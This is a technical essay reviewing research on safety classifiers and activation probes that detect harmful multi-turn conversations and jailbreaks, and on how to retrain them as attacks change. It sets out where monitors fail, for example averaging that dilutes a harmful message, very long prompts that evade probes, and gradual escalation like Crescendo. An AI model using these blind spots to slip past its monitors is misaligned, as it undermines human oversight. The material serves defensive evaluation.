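In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI varied the number of training examples and tested activation probes on a format absent from training. They used activations from a version of GPT-4o on 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for OpenAI's moderation categories, and trained separate probes for harassment and violence. Of the 522 test passages, 149 contained harassment and 222 contained violence. If the 2,088 training passages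 had the same proportions, about 600 contained harassment and 890 contained violence, before any division by format.

They compared three kinds of probe:

- A simple probe takes the activations at the last token of the passage.
- A prompted probe does the same, but only after the researchers have added a question such as whether the passage contains violence. The model's last activations then reflect that question.
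- The third kind uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a large set of features, few of them active at once. The probe takes each feature's highest value anywhere in the passage.

Tillman and Mossing plot AUROC on the familiar format against AUROC on the unfamiliar one for each training size, but they don't state the values or say whether the gap closed as the training set grew. They report that the three kinds of probe performed more alike when the format changed from single prompts to conversations than when the language changed from English to others. The prompted probe did at least as well as the simple one under both changes. On familiar data, its advantage was largest when training examples were scarce, so adding a question, as the prompted probe does, may be an easy alternative to collecting more labels.

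The gap between the two formats would be hard to interpret even with exact numbers. Some probes scored higher on the unfamiliar data than on the familiar data, and Tillman and Mossing point out that one test set may be easier. A fairer comparison would add a probe trained on conversations and test both probes on the same conversations. The paper is also inconsistent about the training data, which is single prompts in the graph's caption but the chat portion in the main text.

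The test sets are also small. If half of the test passages were conversations, about 75 of those would contain harassment and 185 would not. At an AUROC of 0.90, the standard error would be about 0.025, and the AUROCs for the two formats would have to differ by about 0.07 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

The experiment also used a loose definition of "conversation". Any passage containing the special markers that separate speakers counted as one, and some of these passages were fragments of a single message. Harassment and violence are also often apparent from one message. Good transfer in this experiment would therefore be weak evidence of transfer to attacks that spread the signs of harm over many turns.

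### Forty-one conversations among 3,175 examples

Kramár and colleagues report error rates for their cyberattack probes. The training data was close to single-turn, since the published breakdown lists 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and only 41 multi-turn attacks (1.3% of the total). The breakdown leaves out the multi-turn hard negatives that they also describe training on. They chose each probe's threshold using only short prompts.

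The table compares several designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that received instructions but no training for the task.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | Attacks in very long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 63.3% | 8.2% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 5.4% | 75.4% | 1.7% |
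| Attention probe | 10.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 29.3% | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| Selected probe, highest score from a short stretch | 8.6% | 26.3% | 11.5% | 3.0% |
| Probe found by automated search | 9.7% | 32.1% | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 13.5% | 19.7% | 6.1% |

The two linear probes are trained in the same way on the same data and differ only in how they combine the scores of individual tokens. The probe that averages the scores missed 63% of the multi-turn attacks, while the one that uses the highest score missed 5%. Averaging dilutes a harmful message. If one message in five scores 4 and the other four score −2, the average is −0.8 and the conversation looks harmless, but the highest score is still 4.

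Taking the highest score produces more false positives in longer texts. The moving-average probe flagged 1% of ordinary short prompts, 13.6% of ordinary very long ones and three-quarters of the multi-turn hard negatives. It had learned to detect cybersecurity language but not to distinguish attacks from similar harmless discussions. The selected probe combines attention with short stretches of text and has a much better balance of errors.

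Some of the increase in missed attacks may come from the test conversations being harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not trained on the single-turn data, missed about 5 percentage points more of the multi-turn attacks than of the short ones. For the selected probe, the difference was almost 18 points. The change of format probably explains part of the probe's larger increase, though Flash also flagged more of the hard negatives, so it made a different trade-off between missed attacks and false positives.

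An attention probe trained on more varied data missed 29.3% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 35.9% for the original attention probe, although Kramár and colleagues don't mention adding any conversations to the training data. The extra training also helped with long prompts. However, false alarms on ordinary short prompts rose from 0.3% to 0.6%, so the second probe may have caught more attacks partly because it flagged prompts somewhat more readily, not only because it recognised attacks better.

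Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to generalise broadly. Their experiments support this for generalisation across input lengths. To test it for multi-turn attacks, they would also need to train one probe without the 41 conversations and another with several hundred.

Differences on the hard negatives are also uncertain, because there seem to have been only 61 of these conversations (all the percentages in that column are multiples of 1/61). The selected probe flagged seven of them and the attention probe flagged two, and their 95% intervals, 6% to 22% and 1% to 11%, overlap.

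*NeuroFilter* (2026), a paper on AI agents that leak private information, argues that a model's activations drift as a conversation gets longer, so its filter tracks how they change between turns. This drift could be one reason a probe trained on single turns may struggle with conversations, even when a harmful message is still intact. A developer could check for drift by placing the same message at different points in a harmless conversation and comparing the probe's scores.

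### Existing guards on human-written conversations

The gap between Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard on human-written attacks shows that fine-tuned guards also vary widely in how well they handle conversations. In the same comparison, Mishra and colleagues tested CRA-Net, their own detector for conversations, which they had trained only on synthetic data. Its AUROC of 0.919 fell between those of the two guards. Qwen3Guard scored higher than CRA-Net although it was trained on labelled prompts and replies, so a guard did not need training specifically on conversations to do well on these attacks.

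A detector trained on conversations can also do worse than general guards on conversations from a new source. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) presents MTAG-Probe, which is designed mainly to identify the parts of a conversation that led to a safety failure. On held-out conversations from the paper's own two collections, it caught 78.6% of unsafe cases with a false-positive rate of 5.5%. On the human jailbreaks that Li and colleagues collected, it caught 16.8%, compared with 35.2% for Llama Guard and 28.9% for ShieldGemma, Google's guard model. None of the three received the final reply in that test, which may explain part of MTAG-Probe's drop. The test also had no harmless conversations, so the general guards may have caught more only because they flag more conversations of every kind. The result is still a reason not to assume that any multi-turn collection is more useful than a large single-turn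 one.

Another option is to keep a single-turn detector and apply it to one message at a time. Sheta and colleagues did this with GradSafe, whose reference direction comes from single prompts. On the same human jailbreaks, with real chats as the harmless examples, AUROC was 0.810 when the detector scored each message separately and 0.738 when it scored all the user's messages as one text. In conversations with seven or more user messages, the difference was larger (0.862 separately and 0.741 as one text). Joining the messages seems to have diluted the signal, much as averaging did in the Gemini probes.

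Sheta and colleagues also tried replacing the single-prompt reference with one built from multi-turn attacks. In a pilot with 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, AUROC was 0.751 with the multi-turn reference and 0.781 with the single-prompt one. The pilot showed no benefit from multi-turn data, but it was too small to rule one out.

The advantage of scoring messages separately also depended on the language model. With gradients from Qwen2.5-7B instead of Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.561 for separate messages and 0.591 for the full history, both too low to be useful. Even with Llama, separate scoring performed at chance on attacks that escalate gradually, so it can't replace a classifier that takes the whole conversation as input.

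### One case in several formats

Developers can also reuse single-turn data by changing the form of either the data or the input. Kim compressed each conversation into one message so that it looked more like the existing training data. Pham and colleagues instead changed the training data to resemble the inputs a guard may receive. They took 1,000 cases from four public datasets of prompts and replies, and used a language model to write other versions of them.

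The resulting dataset contains 8,482 texts: 1,000 prompts, 496 replies, 1,000 conversations, 3,992 records of single AI agents and 1,994 records of several agents working together. Agent records make up 71% of these texts. Another breakdown in the same paper lists 2,000 conversations instead of 1,000. The conversations are short, averaging 275 tokens.

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard model on these texts with three losses, which are the quantities that training tries to reduce. The ordinary classification loss penalises wrong labels. A contrastive loss pulls together the model's internal representations of texts that share a case and a label. If *s*⁺ is the similarity between a text and one of its partners, the loss for that pair is

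−log( exp(*s*⁺/τ) / Σ exp(*s*/τ) ),

where the sum runs over the other texts in the training batch that serve as comparisons, including the partner. The loss is small only if the partner is much more similar to the text than texts from other cases are. With τ = 0.07, as in this experiment, a partner with a similarity of 0.9 counts 17 times as much as another text with a similarity of 0.7. A third loss penalises the guard for being more or less confident about one version than its performance on the other versions justifies.

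The three tests used unfamiliar agent records or policies absent from the main training data. The table gives average F1.

| Guard | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard before this training | 23.6 |
| Classification loss only | 55.7 |
| Classification and confidence losses | 48.2 |
| Classification and contrastive losses | 69.2 |
| All three losses | 68.7 |

Pham and colleagues raised F1 by 32 points through ordinary fine-tuning on the rewritten cases, which uses only the classification loss. Adding the contrastive loss raised it by another 13.5 points, so the rewritten cases contributed more than the contrastive loss did. With all three losses, the total gain was 45.12 points. Removing the contrastive loss from that combination lowered F1 by 20.50 points, but this drop overstates what the contrastive loss adds to ordinary fine-tuning, because the confidence loss lowered F1 when used without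 it.

A guard that flags everything gets an F1 score of 66.7 on a test where half the cases are unsafe. The full guard scored 66.4 on agent records, 64.8 on records paired with a policy and 74.9 on the remaining test, so we would need its false-positive rates to judge how well it separates safe from unsafe cases.

In the appendix, Pham and colleagues removed one format at a time from the training data. Average F1 fell by only 0.2 points without the conversations, but by 3.2 without the single-agent records and 2.0 without the multi-agent ones. They attribute the small drop to the conversations' similarity to the prompts and replies that the guard had already learned to classify.

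A simpler explanation may be that none of the three tests was built to measure detection of multi-turn attacks. Removing the conversations might have mattered much more on a test that was. The other versions of the same 1,000 cases also stayed in the training set and could have taught the guard much of the same content. Training the guard without conversations and testing it on held-out ones would show how far prompts, replies and agent records can replace conversations in training.

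A second analysis suggests that the original guard represented different versions of a case quite differently. For each text from the 100 cases set aside for development, Pham and colleagues found the text in another format with the most similar internal representation in the guard. The two texts belonged to the same case 2.7% of the time before training, 27.1% after training without the contrastive loss and 39.5% after training with it. These figures are only indirect evidence about detection, because a guard can give two versions the same verdict without representing them similarly.

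Training on several formats reduced the original ability only slightly, with average F1 on eight standard tests of prompts and replies falling by 0.35 points. Pham and colleagues claim better generalisation across formats and policies, but explicitly do not claim robustness to entirely new safety domains. Rewriting a fraud case as a conversation can't teach a classifier about a harm that appears nowhere in the data.

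### Telling a format failure from missing knowledge

When a classifier misses a harmful conversation, it may be unable to recognise the harm in that form, or it may not know the harm at all. A developer can find out by testing the same cases in single-turn and multi-turn form. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) reports that chat models can react differently to identical content depending on whether it arrives in one message or several. The same comparison works for a classifier, and three forms are more informative than two:

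1. The whole request appears in one message.
2. The same message follows several harmless exchanges on other subjects.
3. The request is spread over the conversation, so that no single message contains all of it.

All three forms need the same kind of label, either for the attempt or for its success. Someone also has to check that the third form still pursues the same aim. Pham and colleagues told the generator not to reuse the original wording and to make the label depend on the assistant's behaviour, so their conversations would need changes to be suitable.

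Each harmful case also needs a harmless counterpart in the same three forms. Otherwise a classifier could appear to recognise harm when it is only reacting to the format. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found this problem in probes that detect instructions hidden in material an AI agent retrieves. In the standard test, position in the conversation and text length alone gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, without any activations. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data reduced false alarms on conversations without hidden instructions from 41–80% to 4–27%, depending on the model.

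The pattern of results then suggests what to collect.

| One message | After harmless exchanges | Spread over the conversation | Likely problem | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Missed | Missed | The classifier doesn't know this harm | Single messages about it |
| Caught | Missed | Missed | Length or format hides the message | Another way of combining scores, or existing messages placed in harmless conversations |
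| Caught | Caught | Missed | The classifier doesn't combine evidence from different messages | Conversations in which harm builds up, with matching hard negatives |

In the second row, the developer can still use most of the single-turn data. In the third row, more single messages are unlikely to help, because none of them shows how harmless-looking parts add up to something harmful. If the classifier receives only the latest message, the developer has to add earlier messages to the input before collecting any data.

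A poorly set threshold can make a classifier trained on single-turn examples seem unable to handle conversations. Developers can check for this by running the comparison twice, first with the threshold used in practice and then with separate thresholds for single-turn examples and conversations, each set so that 1% of harmless examples exceed it. If the misses disappear in the second run, the classifier already scores harmful conversations above nearly all harmless ones, so it needs harmless conversations for setting the threshold but no more harmful ones for training.

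Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 200 harmful requests, each written both as a single message and as a conversation. The classifier catches 180 of the single messages but only 150 of the conversations. It misses 14 requests in both forms, 36 only as conversations and 6 only as single messages. A split of 36 to 6 is very unlikely to be due to chance. In 36 of the 50 missed conversations, the classifier recognises the same harm in a single message, so new single-turn examples of unfamiliar harms would directly address at most the other 14.

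## Updating the classifier when new attacks or new traffic appear

A classifier that did well at release can miss more attacks a few months later, because attackers find new approaches and users bring new kinds of conversation. *JailbreaksOverTime* measures this effect on single prompts from 2023. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned on the first month of data and left unchanged for the next nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

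They then tried retraining the detector every week. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks without retraining. Weekly retraining raised this to 99.7%, whether it used human labels or the detector's own predictions, so human labels after the first month did not improve the catch rate on this dataset.

Training a detector on its own labels may work less well on other traffic, because about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the study come from 76 templates. The researchers sampled these templates day by day according to popularity and combined them with different harmful requests. A detector that recognises some copies of a new template can use its own labels to learn the rest. But if it misses every copy, it labels them all harmless and trains itself to let them through. The researchers acknowledge that self-labelling fails against completely new attacks, and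 left multi-turn attacks out of the study.

### The update cycle

An update has five steps, with choices to make at each one.

| Step | Main choices | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find missed cases | User reports, a bounty programme, random samples, a second detector | Each method finds only some kinds of miss |
| Label a few | Human experts, a stronger model, the classifier itself | The classifier's own labels repeat its mistakes |
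| Generate variants | None, a few or thousands per example | The variants share one model's style, or the label no longer fits |
| Retrain | On new examples alone or mixed with old ones | The classifier gets worse at what it could do before |
| Test | On new attacks, old attacks and recent harmless traffic | A gain on new attacks hides a loss elsewhere |

The developer should set aside some of the newly found conversations for testing before generating any variants, keeping conversations from the same user or template together in the split. The developer also has to set a new decision threshold after every retraining, because the same score may no longer mean the same thing.

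### Finding what the classifier missed

Random sampling rarely finds missed attacks. If one in 10,000 unflagged conversations is an attack, labelling 1,000 at random gives about a 10% chance of finding one. A developer therefore needs a way to choose which conversations to label.

One option is to look for unfamiliar inputs. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, trained a small classifier based on GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, to do this for single prompts. The classifier represents each prompt *x* as a list of numbers *f*(*x*). The researchers calculate the average μ of these lists for safe and for unsafe training prompts, and a matrix Σ that describes how the numbers vary together. The distance from a new prompt to either average is

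*d*(*x*) = √( (*f*(*x*) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − μ) ).

If the prompt is far from both averages, the system flags it as unfamiliar and uses it to update the classifier. The update changes only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning and is meant to preserve the classifier's earlier abilities.

The system flagged 95.5% of jailbreaks of unfamiliar types, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. It needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance on a new attack, compared with four for Llama Guard, though the hardest attacks took 38 and 44. After the last update, its median F1 on familiar prompts was 85%, five points above the best Llama Guard version. These results don't show how many new attacks a developer would have to collect, because the number of update steps isn't the number of labelled examples.

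Unfamiliar prompts can be harmless, for instance when a company adds a feature and users start asking about it, so someone should check the labels before the classifier trains on them. Looking for unfamiliar prompts probably works best on attacks that look strange as text, such as encoded requests. A conversation that escalates gradually in everyday language may never be far from the training data, so this method could miss it.

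*JailbreaksOverTime* describes another approach, which starts from prompts that drew a harmful reply. A language model separates the reusable part of the prompt from the specific request, and the system tests whether the reusable part also works with ten other harmful requests. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while the weekly retrained detector missed 0.2%. But it found some computer-generated attacks that the retrained detector missed.

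In many multi-turn attacks, the user adapts each message to the last reply, so there is no reusable part to separate. For these attacks, a developer could run a slower classifier over the replies after the conversation ends, and review any conversation in which it finds a harmful reply.

### One example and a thousand variants

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) reported in *Rapid Response* that a single example of a new attack could be enough to block most similar attacks. They used six attack strategies, including Crescendo, an automated method that escalates over several turns. For each strategy, they took one successful attack and had a language model write up to 1,000 variants in the same style, aimed at many different harmful goals. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on these variants and on harmless queries from WildChat.

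The update reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, averaged over three protected chat models. Peng and colleagues also tested altered versions of each strategy, which they call out-of-distribution, and the success rate fell by 93.6%. The altered version of Crescendo encoded the user's messages but still escalated gradually.

These averages could hide a weakness against Crescendo, the multi-turn strategy. If all six strategies originally succeeded equally often, and every remaining success came from Crescendo, its success rate would still have fallen by at least 97.6% on attacks of the same form. On the altered versions, where 6.4% of all original successes remained, up to 38% of Crescendo's original successes could have remained.

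Peng and colleagues trained the classifier on thousands of attacks generated from a single observed example of each strategy. When they repeated that example instead of generating variants, keeping the amount of training data the same, 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they made 1,000 attempts per strategy to generate variants. The variety of the examples therefore mattered, as well as the number of training steps. Replacing the weakest variant generator with the strongest reduced successful attacks by about 40%, although the trend across generators wasn't perfectly regular.

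This seems to conflict with the spam experiment by Tyagi and Heimersheim, in which a tenfold or twentyfold expansion produced worse probes than a moderate one. The two studies used different kinds of classifier, so each result could be right in its own setting. Peng and colleagues also gave their generator many different harmful goals. Because programs wrote both their training and test attacks, a shared machine-written style would have done less harm than in the spam experiment, which tested probes on emails written by people.

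Every strategy in the test had at least one example in the training data, so the experiment can't show whether an update against one strategy helps with another. Testing this by leaving out each strategy in turn would take six more training runs. Rahman and colleagues found that training chat models on one attack program's conversations did little against another program, which is a reason not to assume that such an update would help.

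The updated guard flagged only slightly more harmless WildChat queries than before. Peng and colleagues point out that the original guard had probably never trained on WildChat, so the update may also have taught it what ordinary WildChat queries look like. On another service, the same update might cause more false alarms.

Peng and colleagues also tested a method that needs less computation, in which a language model writes text patterns that match the observed attack. With one example per strategy, the patterns reduced the success of similar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they worked much less well against altered versions. Such a filter could help for a few days while the developer retrains the classifier. Neither method helps before someone notices the attack, and Peng and colleagues warn against relying on a rapid response where a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

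### Adapting to new traffic

A classifier may also need an update because its users differ from those in the training data, even without an attack. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with their probes for high-stakes conversations. Probes trained on about 8,000 synthetic texts had a mean AUROC above 0.99 on new synthetic texts and about 0.916 on six outside datasets. The synthetic texts were single messages averaging 99 tokens, while the outside datasets included doctor-patient dialogues and long exchanges with tool-using agents.

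They then continued training on 32 to 256 labelled examples from the traffic the probes would monitor, half of them high-stakes. They did this for four of the datasets, three of which have multi-turn conversations, and repeated each run five times.

Even 32 examples improved the results. With more, the probes overtook the best language-model monitor that had received only instructions. McKenzie and colleagues plot the gains in AUROC without stating them, so only the general pattern is available for each design:

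- The attention probe and the softmax probe, which averages token scores but gives high ones more weight, both improved with examples from the new traffic. Both did better with synthetic training first than with the new examples alone, even when there were 256 of them.
- For both designs, synthetic training followed by the new examples worked slightly better than training on everything together.
- In a separate experiment on the amount of synthetic data, the probe that simply averages activations did best with small training sets. The other two needed more data before they overtook it.

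The gains in AUROC must have been fairly small in absolute terms. The best probe already had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development portions of the same four datasets, so an update could have added at most about 0.05 if the test portions were equally difficult. Recall at a low false-positive rate could still have changed much more.

Collecting 32 examples may also take more work than it seems. If one conversation in a hundred is high-stakes, a developer would have to label about 1,600 random conversations to find the 16 positive examples. McKenzie and colleagues avoided this by sampling from balanced datasets after removing ambiguous cases. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, though people agreed with its labels more often (87%) than with each other's (78%).

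The experiment measured improvement on the new traffic, so it doesn't show whether the probes became worse at anything else. McKenzie and colleagues also didn't run it on fine-tuned language models, which have many more weights to change and might gain or lose more from the same examples.

### Damage to earlier abilities

Training a model on new data can make it forget what it learned before. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case with three guard models. They fine-tuned each one on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave it 20 harmful prompts and counted refusals by keyword. They also repeated the fine-tuning with a method designed to protect the guards' earlier abilities.

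| Guard | Refusals before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After protected fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 15% | 25% |

Counting refusals is an odd way to test a classifier. Llama Guard normally writes "safe" or "unsafe", so even before fine-tuning, keyword matching could not label 90% of its outputs as refusing or complying. Its refusal rate rose after fine-tuning, but that is little evidence that it became a better classifier. WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%, but the test used only 20 prompts, so this is a drop from seven refusals to one.

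Granite Guardian's result may not be ordinary forgetting either. In its last layer, the distance between harmful and harmless prompts fell to exactly zero, and so did the similarity to the original activations. Both would happen if the activations had all become zero, so the cause may be a numerical fault.

Hossain and colleagues also used training data unlike those in a normal update. Alpaca has no safety labels and teaches a model to follow instructions, not to classify conversations. When Pham and colleagues retrained Qwen3Guard on labelled safety cases, it lost only 0.35 points on earlier benchmarks. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues is a good reason to rerun old tests after an update, but it doesn't reliably show how much performance a classifier will usually lose.

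Their protective method first identifies 32 directions in the activations that help separate harmful from harmless prompts, using 38 different harmful prompts and 20 harmless ones. During fine-tuning it minimises

loss on the new task + λ × weighted change along these directions.

The weights are larger in directions where the activations are larger. The method raises λ when learning the new task conflicts with preserving the old distinctions, and lowers it when the two agree.

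In a larger test on four benchmarks, the share of attacks that succeeded against WildGuard rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and fell to 3.6% with protection. But the success rate for prompts about physical harm rose from zero to 10%, which Hossain and colleagues attribute to too few such prompts in the set used to define the directions. They report no refusal rate for harmless prompts, so the protected guard may simply have become more likely to refuse in general.

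They also didn't compare their method with mixing old labelled examples into the new training data. Mixing is easier, and a developer who still has the old data should probably try it first.

### When to stop updating

A developer can avoid retraining indefinitely by setting targets in advance. For example, the target might be to catch at least 80% of a new kind of attack at a 1% false-positive rate on recent traffic, without a clear loss on older attacks. With 100 new attacks set aside for testing, the updated classifier would have to catch at least 88 for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach 80%.

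For older attacks, the developer should run the previous and updated versions of the classifier on the same conversations. If, out of 400 attacks, the updated version misses 14 that the previous version caught and catches only four that the previous version missed, the net loss is 2.5 percentage points. If the two versions were equally good at detecting these attacks, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time, so the developer should reject the update and retrain with more of the old examples.

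If results on the old tests hold up but recall on the new attacks is still too low, the developer can double the number of different observed attacks and try again. If the classifier catches fewer than three more of the 100 test attacks after each of two doublings in a row, it makes sense to stop adding similar examples and check the labels, the input and the classifier's design. After a successful update, the developer adds the new test attacks to the old tests for the next round. An unbiased estimate of recall requires a fresh set of attacks, because the developer has used the current ones to decide when to stop.

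### Changing the written policy instead

Some classifiers take a written policy as input, so an operator can change the rules without retraining. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two such models, which reason about the policy before giving a label. The table compares them with the models they were trained from, with GPT-5 and with Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI classifier. In the first test, a model had to label a text correctly under several policies at once.

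| Model | All policies correct | F1, OpenAI moderation data | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The 46.3% score counts an answer as correct only if it is right on every policy. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies came with each text, but if there were ten and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% accuracy per policy.

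OpenAI states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still perform better than these models, and suggests that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. It gives no experiment showing how many examples a classifier needs to gain this advantage. The multi-turn tests in the technical report measure how safely the models behave as chatbots, a use OpenAI advises against, rather than how well they classify conversations.

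Two comparisons described earlier are more relevant to multi-turn conversations. The mental-health classifier that Farinhas and colleagues trained raised fewer false alarms than Llama Guard 3 with the clinical categories in its prompt, and Hu and colleagues' detector beat Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't trained for the task. Training seems to have helped in both cases, although the classifiers also differed in other ways.

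Editing the policy is most useful when the definition of harm changes. If a company starts allowing questions about drug dosages, for example, many labels in its old training set become wrong, but a model that reads the policy can apply the new rule immediately. It can also relabel the old conversations to train a faster classifier, with people checking a sample. A new attack strategy may instead involve content that the policy already prohibits but the classifier fails to recognise. Describing the strategy in the policy might help, but a developer would have to test that on held-out attacks, just as after retraining.

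Running a policy-reading model on everything is often too expensive. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content Safety Reasoner examines. If one of those classifiers misses a new kind of attack, Safety Reasoner never receives the conversation, so editing Safety Reasoner's policy can't help until the developer retrains the smaller classifier.
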